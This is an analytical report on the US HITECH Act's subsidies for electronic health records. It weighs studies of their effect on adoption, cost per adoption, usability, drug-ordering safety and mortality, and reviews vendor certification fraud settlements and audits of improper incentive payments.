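The researchers used difference-in-differences to estimate HITECH's effect. Adoption sped up by 11.0 points a year among eligible hospitals and by 3.2 points a year among ineligible hospitals, which HITECH did not pay. The researchers treat the 3.2 points as the increase that would have happened anyway and credit HITECH with the rest. The difference is 7.8 points a year using the table's rounded figures, and the published estimate is 7.9.

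Over five years, that adds up to about 40 percentage points. Adoption among eligible hospitals rose from 15% in 2010 to 84% in 2015, and without the law it would have reached roughly 45%.

The estimate assumes that adoption would have sped up equally in both groups without HITECH, which may not be true. A psychiatric hospital treats different patients from a general hospital and has less use for some of the ten functions. Adler-Milstein and Jha acknowledged that the groups differed but had no better comparison, because the programme was national. The two groups were also at different stages of adoption when the payments began. New technologies usually spread slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, and general hospitals, many of which lacked only one or two functions, may have been about to enter the fast phase even without a subsidy. If so, the estimate overstates HITECH's effect.

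The comparison with ineligible hospitals could also understate HITECH's effect on adoption. Those hospitals could buy the better products that vendors developed for certification, and they may have copied their neighbours. Any adoption that HITECH caused in these ways would look like part of the background trend.

The estimated effect depends heavily on how growth in adoption is measured. *Meaningful Use of EHRs Among Hospitals Ineligible for Incentives* (Walker, Mora and colleagues, 2016), an earlier study of the same types of hospital from 2009 to 2013, found that adoption grew at similar rates among eligible and ineligible hospitals, but that the gap between them widened. As a hypothetical example, if adoption quadrupled from 2% to 8% in one group and from 12% to 48% in the other, the growth rates would be identical but the gap would widen from 10 percentage points to 40. Comparing percentage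 points would then show a large effect, while comparing ratios would show none. No statistical test can determine which comparison shows what would have happened without the law.

Even if the estimate is right, it covers the effect of HITECH as a whole. Healthcare Innovation reports that Adler-Milstein and Jha could not separate the effect of the payments from that of certification or the regional centres. The estimate also includes any effect of the approaching penalties.

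### Hospitals that stood to gain more

Dranove and colleagues compared general hospitals that could expect large payments with general hospitals that could expect small ones, leaving out psychiatric and rehabilitation hospitals. If the payments encouraged adoption, it should have sped up more at the hospitals that could expect large payments.

The study covered 854 independent hospitals that had no advanced system at the start of 2006. It excluded hospitals in chains, where head office may decide for every hospital. For each hospital, the study calculated the first-year HITECH payment as a percentage of running costs. It based the calculation on patients from 2006 to 2008, so that hospitals that later took in more Medicaid patients to earn a bigger payment would not distort the result. The payment averaged 4.7% of running costs.

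They then estimated the chance that a hospital without an advanced system would sign a contract for one in a given year. In simplified form, their model for the years after 2008 is:

chance of adopting = chance without HITECH × 1.12^*H*

where *H* is the payment as a percentage of running costs. Each extra percentage point raises the chance by about 12%. For the average hospital, 1.12 to the power of 4.7 is about 1.7, so HITECH raised the yearly chance by around 70%. Before the law the chance had been 9.6% a year, which implies an increase to about 16%.

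The timing supports the view that the payments increased adoption. From 2006 to 2008, hospitals that would later qualify for large payments were slower to adopt than the others, and this difference was stable. It began to change in 2009, when hospitals first knew about the money. The estimate is imprecise, though, and the true increase in the chance of adoption could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to more than 100%.

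It is also hard to separate the effects of payments and penalties in this comparison. A hospital with many Medicare patients could expect a larger payment, but it also had more to lose from Medicare's rate cuts. Some of the subsidy's apparent effect may have come from hospitals trying to avoid the penalty.

The researchers used the model to estimate that 67% of independent hospitals would have adopted by 2011 without HITECH. The actual figure was 77%, so the law added 10 percentage points, and about two-thirds of the increase since 2008 would have happened without it.

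### What each additional adoption cost

Independent hospitals that had adopted by 2011 stood to receive an average of $6.2 million each. Imagine 100 of these hospitals. By 2011, 77 have adopted, and the government pays them $477 million. Only 10 adopted because of the law, so each additional adoption costs:

$6.2 million × 0.77 / 0.10 = about $48 million

The other 67 hospitals receive $415 million for a decision they would have made anyway. The cost per additional adoption depends heavily on how much adoption HITECH is estimated to have added. If it added 5 percentage points instead of 10, each additional adoption would cost about $95 million, and if it added 15, about $32 million.

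The $48 million is the cost to the government rather than to society. Most of it is a transfer from taxpayers to hospitals that already had systems, which could spend the money on other things. The resources used for an additional system were closer to its price of $10 million or more. The payments also gave early adopters a reason to meet the Meaningful Use requirements, a benefit the calculation doesn't include.

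Dranove and colleagues thought it was politically impractical to pay only the hospitals that needed a subsidy to adopt, partly because this would have seemed unfair to those that had bought systems early with their own money. It would also have encouraged hospitals to delay adopting the next useful technology in the hope of a subsidy. The researchers suggest that penalties might have achieved the same use of electronic records for much less money, because a penalty costs the government nothing when a hospital was going to adopt anyway.

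Some of the subsidy may have gone to the software vendors. Seven vendors held 75% of the market, and sellers in a concentrated market can raise prices when the government subsidizes their customers. Dranove and colleagues note this possibility but had no price data to test it.

A similar calculation from Adler-Milstein and Jha's results gives a much lower cost. Hospitals received $20.9 billion up to 2015. If HITECH raised adoption by 40 percentage points among 4,268 hospitals, it caused about 1,700 additional adoptions at roughly $12 million each. Adler-Milstein told the University of Michigan that the money might not feel well spent yet, but that she believed it would in ten years.

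### Do the two hospital studies conflict?

Dranove and colleagues estimate that HITECH raised adoption by 10 percentage points in three years, while Adler-Milstein and Jha estimate nearly 8 points every year for five years. Much of the difference comes from what they measured. Suppose a hospital signed a contract for electronic ordering in 2007, and HITECH money then led it to install the remaining functions by 2013. Adler-Milstein and Jha would count it as a new adopter after 2010, but Dranove and colleagues would count it as having adopted before the law existed. HITECH could easily have had a small effect on whether hospitals started and a large one on whether they finished, especially since Meaningful Use required a whole set of functions.

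The studies also cover different periods. Dranove and colleagues' analysis ends in 2011, the first year of payments, when many hospitals still had two years to qualify for the full amount. Adler-Milstein and Jha treat 2009 and 2010 as years before the programme, although hospitals were already responding to it. This overstates the earlier trend and so lowers their estimate.

The studies are harder to reconcile on how long adoption would have taken without the law. Using an S-shaped curve, Dranove and colleagues estimated that adoption without HITECH would have reached 77% in 2013, two years later than it actually did. Adler-Milstein and Jha's results imply that adoption without HITECH would have been rising by about 6 percentage points a year. At that rate, hospitals would have reached their actual 2015 level about six years later. An S-shaped curve would shorten that delay, since adoption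 would have sped up.

Neither figure shows whether the law changed which hospitals eventually adopted or only when they did. The curve without HITECH reaches 77% in 2013, two years after the actual share did, but by then the actual share was higher still, so a gap remained. The catching-up is also partly an assumption, because an S-shaped curve is designed to keep rising towards its ceiling.

Still, both teams thought that the law mainly brought purchases forward. Adler-Milstein and Jha suspected that electronic records were already in many hospitals' long-term plans and that the payments "may have simply moved it up on the priority list", as quoted in Healthcare Innovation. They thought this helped explain why the programme succeeded when many other payment schemes had failed to change what hospitals did. Their explanation fits the view that hospitals were delaying purchases better than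 the view that they would never have bought.

### Why the effect on doctors is less clear

Stephen Mennemeyer of the University of Alabama at Birmingham and colleagues looked for the same effect among doctors and found little. They used surveys from 2001 to 2013 for any electronic record and from 2006 to 2013 for basic systems. They projected how adoption would have grown without HITECH, then compared the projection with actual adoption in 2009–10, before payments began, and in 2011–13, afterward.

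Adoption of any electronic record was perhaps 7% above the projection, but the difference was not statistically significant and shrank or turned negative in other models, according to Healthcare Dive. The analysis found no substantial effect on adoption of basic systems. Wyatt (2015), in *HITECH Act did not speed up electronic health record adoption as hoped*, quotes Mennemeyer's conclusion that "imitation" drove most of the adoption.

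The word has a technical meaning here. The Bass model, a standard description of how new products spread, assumes that the chance of a person adopting in a given period is:

*p* + *q* × *F*

where *F* is the share of people who have already adopted. The number *p* stands for people who adopt without looking at others ("innovation"), and *q* for the pull of those who already have ("imitation"). Mennemeyer and colleagues found that *p* was small. Their explanation of *q*, however, includes doctors who were responding to mandates as well as doctors who were copying their peers. HITECH's penalties could be part of what they call imitation, so a large *q* doesn't show that the law was unimportant.

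Kharrazi and colleagues fitted the same kind of model to hospitals and got a different result. Outside influences mattered more in the early stages of installation, and imitation became more important later. They credit the federal payments with much of the early progress. But this kind of model can show only that something outside the hospitals influenced adoption. It can't separate the effect of HITECH from that of falling prices or better software.

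The doctors' study has no comparison group, because nearly all office doctors could claim the payments. Its estimate of HITECH's effect therefore depends on a projection of how adoption would have grown without the program. Adoption was already rising quickly, and by 2011, the first year of payments, 54% of doctors had some kind of electronic record, according to the CDC. The more of that growth the projection assumes would have continued anyway, the smaller the estimated effect. In a conference paper a year earlier, the same team (Ford and colleagues) concluded that the subsidies had encouraged adoption, though unevenly across types of provider. The published result is better read as a failure to find a clear effect than as proof that there was none.

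Doctors may also have responded less strongly than hospitals. Adler-Milstein and Jha pointed out that hospitals have managers and technical staff who can work through a complicated payment scheme, while small practices do not. They also thought that software for doctors' offices was less mature than hospital software in 2009. Everson and colleagues report that participation by doctors peaked in 2013 and then fell as some left the programme.

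The Congressional Budget Office's original forecast was too low for hospitals and too high for doctors. The office expected the law to bring 70% of hospitals and 90% of doctors to qualifying systems by 2019. Hospitals passed 90% years before then, while doctors were still at about 78% in 2021.

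## Why were the subsidised records hard to use, and did patients benefit?

HITECH got the records installed, but many doctors disliked using them. In *The HITECH Era in Retrospect*, Halamka and Tripathi (2017) blame the way the government wrote the rules. They had more than 50 years' combined experience in health software and thought the speed of adoption was close to miraculous, but they complain that the programme lost the goodwill of the doctors who had to use the software.

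### How the rules shaped the software

The government wanted value for its billions by fixed dates. Doctors had little commercial reason to change how they delivered care, so Meaningful Use became the way to make them change. According to Halamka and Tripathi, this led to requirements about process instead of results. Doctors had to enter specific data in set ways, some of it for quality measures that had no effect on their pay. They had to do this in visits of about 12 minutes, and they also had to learn new billing codes and privacy rules during the same period.

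Certification set detailed requirements for functions and workflow, and meeting them left vendors' programmers little time to improve their products for users. The payment deadlines probably made this worse, because they gave hospitals good reason to buy whatever certified product was ready.

Meaningful Use also required providers to exchange records before anyone had built a national system for matching patients to their records or a directory of providers' electronic addresses. It set a target for the number of secure messages sent, which some organizations met without helping any patients.

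Halamka and Tripathi argue from experience and don't measure how much engineering time certification took. Some later evidence fits their account. *Electronic Health Record Usability, Satisfaction, and Burnout for Family Physicians* found that doctors were more likely to be very satisfied with an electronic record if they could enter data easily, find what they needed and work in their normal way. Screen readability made no clear difference. Rules that prescribe data entry and workflow would probably harm the features that mattered most, but the study did not compare certified software with software built without the rules.

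### A failing grade from doctors

Melnick, Dyrbye and colleagues (2019), in *The Association Between Perceived Electronic Health Record Usability and Professional Burnout*, asked American doctors to rate their electronic health records on the System Usability Scale. This standard questionnaire for all kinds of technology gives a product a score out of 100, based on how far users agree with ten statements about it. Neutral answers throughout give a score of 50, and the average across earlier studies of other products is 68.

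The 870 doctors who completed the questionnaire gave their records an average score of 45.9, which ranks in the bottom 9% and counts as an F. Only 17% of the doctors invited to the main survey took part, but the researchers followed up a sample of those who didn't and found a similar level of burnout. This makes it less likely that mainly unhappy doctors replied.

About 46% of the doctors had at least one symptom of burnout. Each extra point on the usability scale was associated with 3% lower odds of burnout, after adjustment for specialty, working hours and other differences. If better usability caused all of that difference, raising the average score from 46 to 68 would multiply the odds by 0.97^22, or about 0.51, and the share of doctors with symptoms would fall from 46% to about 30%.

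That is probably too optimistic. The survey covered a single point in time, and exhausted doctors may judge their software more harshly. But emergency doctors and neurologists, who are at high risk of burnout, rated their records relatively well. Usability accounted for only 5.8% of the variation in burnout scores.

Melnick and colleagues also cite time studies in which doctors spent one to two hours on records and desk work for every hour with patients, and another one to two hours of their own time each day on records. Doctors also had desk work with paper charts, so these figures don't show how much time the software added. The choice of software can make a large difference. *Digital solutions in acute medicine* (Subbe, Kinderlerer and Jani, 2026) cites research in which tasks took up to nine times as long in one commercial system as in another.

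### Certified without proper user testing

Certification was supposed to make vendors pay attention to usability. Under the 2014 criteria, vendors had to name the process they used to design software around its users' needs, test eight functions with users and publish the results. ONC endorsed guidelines that called for at least 15 test participants who resembled the real users.

Raj Ratwani of MedStar Health and colleagues looked for the test reports of 50 leading vendors and found 41; the other nine were not publicly available, according to Medical Xpress' *Lack of adherence to usability testing standards for electronic health record products* (2015). All 41 vendors had certification, but 34% had not named a design process, which certification required. 63% had tested their product on fewer than 15 people, 17% had included no doctors and 5% had used their own employees.

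The vendors' own scores were much better than the doctors'. *Evaluating Improvements and Shortcomings in Clinician Satisfaction With Electronic Health Record Usability* (Gomes and Ratwani, 2019) compared 27 vendors' reports for products certified under the 2014 and 2015 criteria. The average score was 73.2 under the 2014 criteria and 75.0 under the 2015 criteria, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

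| Product | System Usability Scale score |
|---|---|
| Google search | 93 |
| Cash machine | 82 |
| Health records, reported by vendors (2015 criteria) | 75 |
| Average across studies | 68 |
| Microsoft Excel | 57 |
| Health records, rated by doctors (2017–18) | 46 |

The gap of nearly 30 points between the two health record scores isn't an exact measure of exaggeration, because the scores come from different products and different people. Vendors reported results from their own tests, while Melnick and colleagues asked doctors about systems they used every day, after hospitals had set them up. But the gap does show that certification scores were a poor guide to what a hospital's doctors would think. Products could also be certified despite poor scores, and about a quarter of those in the later group scored below 68.

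Hospitals also had trouble learning from each other. Many leading vendors restricted the publication of screenshots, which researchers need to explain usability problems. *Assessing the Status Quo of EHR Accessibility, Usability, and Knowledge Dissemination* quotes a hospital's technology chief who could not share the document that set out the restrictions.

### Did ordering drugs become safer?

The most direct evidence on safety comes from a test that hospitals run on their own installed systems. The Leapfrog Group, a patient-safety organization, supplies invented patients with detailed medical histories. A clinician enters drug orders for them, many based on real cases in which a patient was injured or died, and records whether the system gives a warning. Some of the orders are harmless, so a hospital can't score well by setting its software to warn about everything. The test has a six-hour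 time limit.

Classen, Holmgren and colleagues (2020), in *National Trends in the Safety Performance of Electronic Health Record Systems*, analysed results from 2,314 hospitals:

| Share of dangerous orders that triggered a warning | 2009 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| All orders | 53.9% | 65.6% |
| Basic checks (such as allergies and clashes between drugs) | 69.8% | 85.6% |
| Advanced checks (such as the patient's age, diagnosis or test results) | 29.6% | 46.1% |

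By 2018 the systems caught 98% of orders for drugs to which the patient was allergic, but only 33% of orders that were dangerous because of the patient's diagnosis. Basic checks, like the one for allergies, may be easier because the software mostly compares the order with a list. An advanced check has to combine the order with information from elsewhere in the record.

The number of hospitals taking the test rose from 157 to 1,812, so the two columns describe largely different groups. Hospitals volunteered for the test, and Classen and colleagues think the volunteers were probably more interested in safety than other hospitals, so results nationally may have been worse. Still, a system that catches two-thirds of dangerous orders is a useful extra check, because a paper order triggers no automatic warning. An earlier study of the same test found that hospitals with higher scores had fewer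 preventable drug injuries.

Systems that were easier to use were only slightly safer. In *Inpatient EHR User Experience and Hospital EHR Safety Performance*, Classen, Longhurst and colleagues (2023) compared the safety test scores of 112 hospitals with usability ratings from 5,689 of their doctors. Each additional point on the five-point rating scale went with a safety score 1.1 percentage points higher. Hospitals' safety scores ranged from 30% to 97%, so usability explains very little of the difference between them.

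### Did fewer patients die?

Leila Agha studied Medicare patients from 1998 to 2005, before HITECH, and found that adopting health IT did not change average rates of death or readmission. Medical spending on patients rose after adoption and was 4% higher within about four years. Bronsoler, Doyle and Van Reenen (2021) describe her work in their review of the field, *The Impact of Healthcare IT on Clinical Quality, Productivity and Workers*, and suggest that the systems may have done more to help hospitals bill than to help them treat patients.

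Lin, Jha and Adler-Milstein (2018), in *Electronic Health Records Associated With Lower Hospital Mortality*, found a more hopeful result for 2008 to 2013. They counted the functions in each hospital's record system instead of sorting hospitals into adopters and non-adopters. Their data covered 3,249 hospitals and deaths within 30 days among patients aged 65 and over with any of 15 common conditions, according to UCSF's *Hospital Quality Improves Over Time with EHRs, Study Finds* (2018). Each function a hospital already had in 2008 was associated with a death rate 0.11 percentage points higher that year. As hospitals gained experience, the rate fell by 0.09 points a year for each of those functions. Each newly added function was associated with a further fall of 0.21 points a year.

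The average hospital began with 5.7 functions and 13.46 deaths per 100 admissions, as MDLinx's *Despite initial challenges, EHRs are being associated with reduced hospital mortality rates* reports. Compared with a hospital that had no functions, its expected difference in deaths per 100 admissions after *t* years, before counting new functions, is:

5.7 × (0.11 − 0.09 × *t*)

This starts at 0.63 extra deaths and falls to zero after about 15 months. After five years there are 1.9 fewer deaths, a reduction of about one-seventh.

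An effect that large seems doubtful because hospitals that kept improving their records were probably improving other things too. The researchers suggest that installing electronic records prompted wider efforts to raise quality at small hospitals. Small and non-teaching hospitals accounted for most of the gains. Large teaching hospitals may have had less room to improve because they were already working on quality.

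*Effect of electronic records on mortality among patients* (Bogale, Derseh and colleagues, 2024) pooled 42 studies, mostly American, and found 5% to 6% lower odds of death with electronic records. For a hospital with 13.46 deaths per 100 admissions, that would mean about 0.6 or 0.7 fewer deaths per 100 admissions. Roughly two-thirds of the individual studies of EHRs found no significant effect, and two found that deaths increased. Small studies can easily miss an effect of this size, so these results don't necessarily contradict the pooled one.

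*Health Information Technology Continues to Show Positive Effect on Medical Outcomes* (Kruse and Beane, 2018) gives a more favourable figure, with 30 of 37 studies reporting improvements. But most of those studies tested other technology, such as web-based programmes and telemedicine, so they provide little evidence about the records HITECH subsidised.

Better hospitals may adopt electronic records earlier, so researchers have tried to separate the effect of the records from the quality of the hospital. Miller and Tucker studied births from 1995 to 2006 and estimated that a 10% increase in adoption reduced newborn deaths by 3%. When they used changes in state privacy laws to isolate adoption unrelated to hospital quality, the estimated benefit was larger but less precise. Another team studied emergency patients whose hospital depended partly on which ambulance company collected them. Patients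 taken to a hospital that had treated them before were more likely to survive, but only in the years after HITECH. This could be because the hospital could now call up their history, although the researchers regard the evidence as suggestive.

Bronsoler and colleagues conclude that health IT has improved care modestly, slowly and unevenly. In the most recent review, Subbe and colleagues are less positive about deaths, for which they call the evidence inconsistent, but they find well-documented reductions in prescribing errors. Their review covers emergency hospital care from a British perspective, so it doesn't assess HITECH itself. Still, better drug safety is the benefit with the most consistent support.

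### Having a record and using it well

Much of the variation between studies may come from treating all hospitals with electronic records as if they used them the same way. Vendor choice explained only about 10% of the variation in scores on the safety test. Each leading vendor had at least one hospital with a perfect score and others that did much worse. The software could evidently perform the checks, but hospitals had to configure and maintain them.

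Working practices also seem to matter. Bronsoler and colleagues describe a study of 304 nursing homes in New York State, where productivity rose by about 1% after homes installed electronic records. Homes that encouraged staff to solve problems and make decisions together gained at least 1.5% more than those with average practices. Similarly, hospitals near skilled IT workers had saved money while others had not.

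Hospitals can also use electronic records to share information. *The Impact of Health Information Sharing on Hospital Costs* (Cho, 2021) compared hospitals by how many of four kinds of partner, such as outside hospitals and clinics, they exchanged data with. A hospital that shared with all four cost Medicare about 1.2% less per episode of care than one that shared with none. The difference is small, and hospitals that share widely may be better organized in other ways, which could explain it. Nearly all of these hospitals already had electronic records, so counting adopters would not have revealed the difference.

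### Competition and new products

If certification took up vendors' engineers, it might also have discouraged new companies. *Association of the Meaningful Use Electronic Health Record Incentive Program* (Lite, Gordon and Stern, 2020) looked at nearly 71,000 venture capital investments in American companies from 2000 to 2018. It used seed funding, the earliest stage of investment, as a sign of new business activity.

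| Seed deals as a share of all deals | Before HITECH | After HITECH |
|---|---|---|
| Companies working with health records | 2.5% | 15.5% |
| All health IT companies | 2.9% | 23.8% |
| All venture capital | 3.8% | 19.2% |

Total investment in health IT also rose, from $2.7 billion before the law to $6.2 billion after it. The share of seed deals grew by 13.6 percentage points more in health IT than in other health care, but no more than in other IT. The comparison with other IT is more informative because cloud computing was creating opportunities for software companies of every kind. It provides no evidence that HITECH attracted new companies or drove them away.

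The results are compatible with Halamka and Tripathi's account, which described lost work inside established vendors. Start-ups may have built products around the records while those vendors were busy with certification.

Bronsoler and colleagues report that three companies, Epic, Meditech and Cerner, held more than 65% of the market for electronic health records in 2015. They argue that a dominant vendor gains from making its system hard to combine with a rival's, because hospitals then find it harder to switch. Halamka and Tripathi call this explanation for poor data sharing a myth, and say that providers share data once they have a business reason to. Congress responded to the problem in 2016 by setting new requirements for data exchange.

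A large market share wasn't a reliable sign of safety. In the drug-ordering tests, the most widely used vendor had the highest average score, 67.4%, but the second most widely used had one of the lowest, 54.5%.

### How much of the burden came from HITECH?

Defenders of the programme can point out that hospitals cannot learn to use electronic records well until they have them. Adler-Milstein told UCSF that digitization had taken a decade to pay off in other industries. In her study with Lin and Jha, hospitals did worse before they saw benefits, so adopting earlier would also have brought the benefits sooner. Halamka and Tripathi say Meaningful Use sped up the spread of common codes for diseases, laboratory tests and drugs, which different systems need to interpret each other's data.

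This is a good argument for adopting electronic records, but a weaker one for HITECH's approach, because many hospitals would have bought them a few years later anyway, perhaps with better software. The programme's net benefit is the value of those extra years of experience, minus the burden of using immature products and complying with the rules.

Some of the work that doctors blamed on their records also had other causes. Insurers often require approval before a treatment, and both insurers and the government want notes that justify the bill or show that care met a quality standard. Melnick, Harry and colleagues (2020), in *Perceived Electronic Health Record Usability as a Predictor of Task Load*, point out that these tasks would exist whatever the software looked like, and that an electronic record may even make them easier. In their survey, usability explained only 3% of the variation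 in doctors' workload. But they measured the mental, physical and time demands of the whole working day, so software was unlikely to explain much of the variation. Meaningful Use itself also added to the quality reporting, so HITECH is partly to blame for the paperwork.

British hospitals don't bill insurers for most care, yet Subbe and colleagues describe similar complaints there about poor design and extra administrative work. This suggests that American billing rules aren't the whole explanation. But many of the products used around the world come from American vendors, so British doctors may be using software designed around those rules.

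AI tools that listen to a consultation and draft the notes could do some of the typing. Subbe and colleagues cite evidence that these tools raise productivity and give doctors more time with patients, but say there is little evidence on how to use them on hospital wards. The tools might speed up note-writing without reducing how much information insurers and regulators want in the notes.

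## How were the payments and the certification gamed?

HITECH payments required both certification of the software and an attestation by the hospital or doctor using it. Prosecutors later accused several vendors of rigging the certification test. Auditors found that many doctors could not support their attestations, though often because they had not kept the paperwork.

### Sixteen drug codes

eClinicalWorks, a Massachusetts company, sold one of the most widely used record systems for doctors' offices. The government set out its case against the company in the Justice Department's *United States' Complaint in Intervention* (2017). eClinicalWorks denied wrongdoing and said it settled to avoid the cost and uncertainty of litigation, according to Health Data Management's *Why the eClinicalWorks settlement may rattle the industry*. No court ruled on the allegations.

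The 2014 certification criteria required software to send prescriptions using RxNorm, a standard list with a separate code for each drug, form and dose. Testers followed a script that used 16 drugs, and vendors could read it beforehand. According to the complaint, eClinicalWorks typed the codes for those 16 drugs into its software instead of giving it access to the whole list. The software passed the test in July 2013.

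The certification body tested the drug codes again in May 2015. It used the same script and the same 16 drugs, so eClinicalWorks passed again, although its customers' systems still weren't sending RxNorm codes. The company introduced the codes for most customers by August 2016, and told the government in December, after learning of the investigation.

Until then, eClinicalWorks's software used other drug codes, some of them wrong. A business partner warned in 2014 and 2015 that some prescriptions carried a code that did not match the drug's description. In 2016 the company told customers that such an error could lead a pharmacy to dispense the wrong drug or strength.

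The government alleged other faults that certification had missed. The software's audit log, which is supposed to record what each user did, sometimes showed that a doctor had created an order for a scan when the doctor had only changed it, and it did not reliably record deletions. The company had acknowledged faults in the log in 2009, 2012 and 2013. Warnings about drug interactions also stopped working if a doctor customized a prescription.

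The software could also make doctors' results look better than they were. Under Stage 1, doctors had to provide a summary after more than half of office visits, but the software counted only one visit per patient. Suppose a doctor sees 100 patients three times each and gives each patient one summary. The true rate is 100 out of 300, or 33%, which is below the required level. But if the visit counted for each patient is the one with a summary, the software reports 100%. An auditor noticed the problem in 2012, and an employee wrote in an internal email that the company had known "for a long time".

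By November 2016, 39,480 providers using the software had attested to Meaningful Use. If each received the average of $31,000, the government paid them about $1.2 billion. eClinicalWorks settled for $155 million, about an eighth of that. The government's real loss is hard to estimate, because the doctors did get electronic records, even if faulty ones. Prosecutors did not pursue the doctors. *False Claims Act Settlement with eClinicalWorks Raises Questions for Electronic Health Record*, by the law firm McDermott, suggests that this was partly because the doctors had reasonably trusted the certification, and the law punishes only people who knowingly make false claims.

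The company and three of its founders shared responsibility for nearly all of the $155 million settlement, according to the Justice Department's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $155 Million to Settle False Claims*. A developer paid $50,000 and two project managers paid $15,000 each. The settlement also covered alleged kickbacks, such as payments of up to $250 to customers who acted as references. McDermott thought some of these arrangements could be seen as ordinary marketing. Still, they weakened another check on quality, since a doctor who asked an existing user about the software might be talking to someone the company was paying.

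The case began with Brendan Delaney, a former British police officer whom New York City hired in 2010 to work on the software at the Rikers Island jail. *Death By 1,000 Clicks*, a 2019 investigation by KFF Health News and *Fortune*, reports that Delaney found unreliable medication lists and 1,884 laboratory tests with no recorded result. He later said the city's health department had been indifferent, Siwicki reports in *eClinicalWorks whistleblower*. He sued in May 2015 under the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue on the government's behalf and keep part of any money recovered. He received about $30 million.

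Owen Foster, a federal prosecutor in Vermont, separately came across the same software while defending the government in a malpractice case over a woman who had died of a brain aneurysm. Her doctor had ordered a head scan, but the software had allegedly never sent the order.

### Greenway and NextGen

In 2019, Greenway Health, a Florida vendor, agreed to pay $57.25 million to settle a False Claims Act case. The Justice Department's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $57.25 Million to Settle False Claims* alleges that Greenway altered the software it ran during the certification test so that it appeared to use the required medical vocabulary. The company also knew that an earlier version miscalculated how often doctors provided visit summaries, and allegedly left the error in place so that its customers would still be paid.

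NextGen Healthcare agreed to pay $31 million in 2023. According to the Justice Department's *Electronic Health Records Vendor NextGen Healthcare Inc. to Pay $31 Million*, the company passed certification testing using an auxiliary product designed only to run the test scripts, and the version it released to customers lacked some required functions, including the ability to record vital signs. During the investigation, NextGen's chief executive, Rusty Frantz, told KFF Health News, "This company was not dishonest, but it was not effective four years ago."

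Both of these settlements also ended without a finding of liability. Together with the eClinicalWorks settlement, they total about $243 million, or 0.6% of the $38 billion that HITECH paid out. This total includes only cases that prosecutors discovered and pursued, so it doesn't measure how common cheating was.

### What happened when doctors vouched for themselves

Halamka and Tripathi report that many organizations met the target for secure messages by sending them to "dead letter boxes". An audit would not have stopped this, because the organizations had sent the messages. The government would have needed a different target, such as the number of referrals in which the specialist received the patient's notes.

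Other doctors were paid without meeting the rules. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Medicare Paid Hundreds of Millions in Electronic Health Record Incentive Payments* (2017) describes a sample of 100 doctors and other professionals. Auditors at the federal health department chose them at random from the 250,470 whom Medicare had paid between May 2011 and June 2014, excluding those a contractor had already audited.

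Fourteen of the 100 failed. Twelve could not produce the necessary records, such as an assessment of security risks or a list of patients with a particular condition. Another reported on 90 days instead of a full year. The last saw fewer than 20% of patients at a location with certified software, when the rules required at least half.

These 14 had received $291,222 improperly, which is an average of $2,912 across the whole sample. The auditors scaled this up to everyone Medicare had paid:

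$2,912 × 250,470 = about $729 million

This is 12% of the $6.1 billion in payments. The estimate is rough because it comes from a sample of 100, and the auditors' 90% confidence interval ran from $402 million to $1.06 billion.

A missing document doesn't prove that a doctor lied, or even failed to do the work. CMS (2019) wrote in a letter to Senator Charles Grassley that it had demanded $293,183 from the 14 professionals, including a small amount it found on review. Eight appealed and supplied documents, and CMS cancelled $109,120 of the demands. If appeals had succeeded at the same rate across the country, the estimate would fall to about $461 million, or 8% of payments.

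CMS recovered very little of it. In *Q & A*, Grassley complained that the agency had recovered about $2.5 million, which he called "a spit in the ocean". Even that figure overstates the recovery, because most of the money came from a different mistake. CMS had already collected $2.14 million from professionals who switched between Medicare and Medicaid (CMS 2017). The inspector general found that CMS had paid many of them the higher first-year rate twice. By April 2019, CMS had recovered $166,694 from the 14 professionals who failed the audit.

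Hospitals did better in a later audit. The inspector general found errors in 50 of 99 hospital payments and estimated $93.6 million in incorrect payments, according to Health Data Management's *OIG*, but the American Hospital Association (AHA) reports that the errors amounted to less than 1% of the net money paid. One cause, unrelated to hospitals' honesty about their records, was that CMS had left labor and delivery services out of its calculations.

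### Did electronic records inflate hospital bills?

Medicare pays hospitals a set amount for each stay, based on the patient's main illness or procedure and any complications. In 2008 a patient admitted for diabetes had a payment weight of 0.67 with no qualifying complication, 0.80 with one and 1.09 with a major one. A hospital with a base rate of, say, $5,000 would receive $3,350, $4,000 or $5,450. The hospital can earn more by recording a complication that it would otherwise have overlooked. It can also exaggerate the patient's condition, which is called upcoding. Templates and copied notes make both easier.

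In 2012 journalists reported that hospitals with electronic records were billing Medicare significantly more than hospitals using paper. The health secretary and the attorney general then warned the industry not to "game the system". Jha recalls in KFF Health News' *Study* that Adler-Milstein was sceptical and suspected hospitals had already been billing as much as they could.

The two researchers compared 393 hospitals that adopted electronic records between 2008 and 2012 with 782 that did not, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Study*. Billing rose at essentially the same rate in both groups. The University of Michigan's *Electronic health records don't increase Medicare fraud, study finds* (2014) adds that the result held at hospitals with the most reason to upcode, such as for-profit ones.

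The answer may depend on how researchers measure billing. Gowrisankaran, Joiner and Lin (2016), in *Does Hospital Electronic Medical Record Adoption Lead To Upcoding or More Accurate Coding?*, point out that Adler-Milstein and Jha used the average payment weight of a hospital's patients. Another 2014 study, by Li, used the share of patients whom the hospital put in the best-paid category for their illness. The average can also change when a hospital starts treating different illnesses, so Li's measure more closely reflects the decision to upcode. But neither measure can distinguish a false complication from a real one that the hospital used to miss.

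To separate the two, the same team used a 2007 reform that made hospitals provide more specific evidence of complications. The 2022 revision of *How Do Hospitals Respond to Payment Incentives?*, by Gowrisankaran, Joiner and Lin, found that use of top codes then rose by 2.0 percentage points at hospitals that already had electronic records, relative to those without. If these hospitals were upcoding, top codes should have increased most where they paid best, which was the pattern before the reform but not after it. Hospitals with electronic records also reported more preventable complications of their own treatment, which reduced their payments.

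The researchers concluded that electronic records mainly made it cheaper to code patients completely. If every hospital had responded like the early adopters, Medicare would have paid an extra $1.03 billion a year, or about 0.7% of its 2018 spending on hospital admissions.

*Do Electronic Health Record Systems Increase Medicare Reimbursements?* (Ganju, Atasoy and Pavlou, 2022) also estimated an increase of about $1 billion a year, but attributed more of it to misuse. After adopting electronic ordering, hospitals reported sicker patients. This rise in reported severity was smaller where Medicare's recovery auditors, who look for incorrect payments, were active. Auditors who had learned to recognize templates and copied notes reduced it most. The auditors' effect is hard to explain if all the extra coding was accurate, although some hospitals may have stopped claiming for genuine complications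 to avoid disputes.

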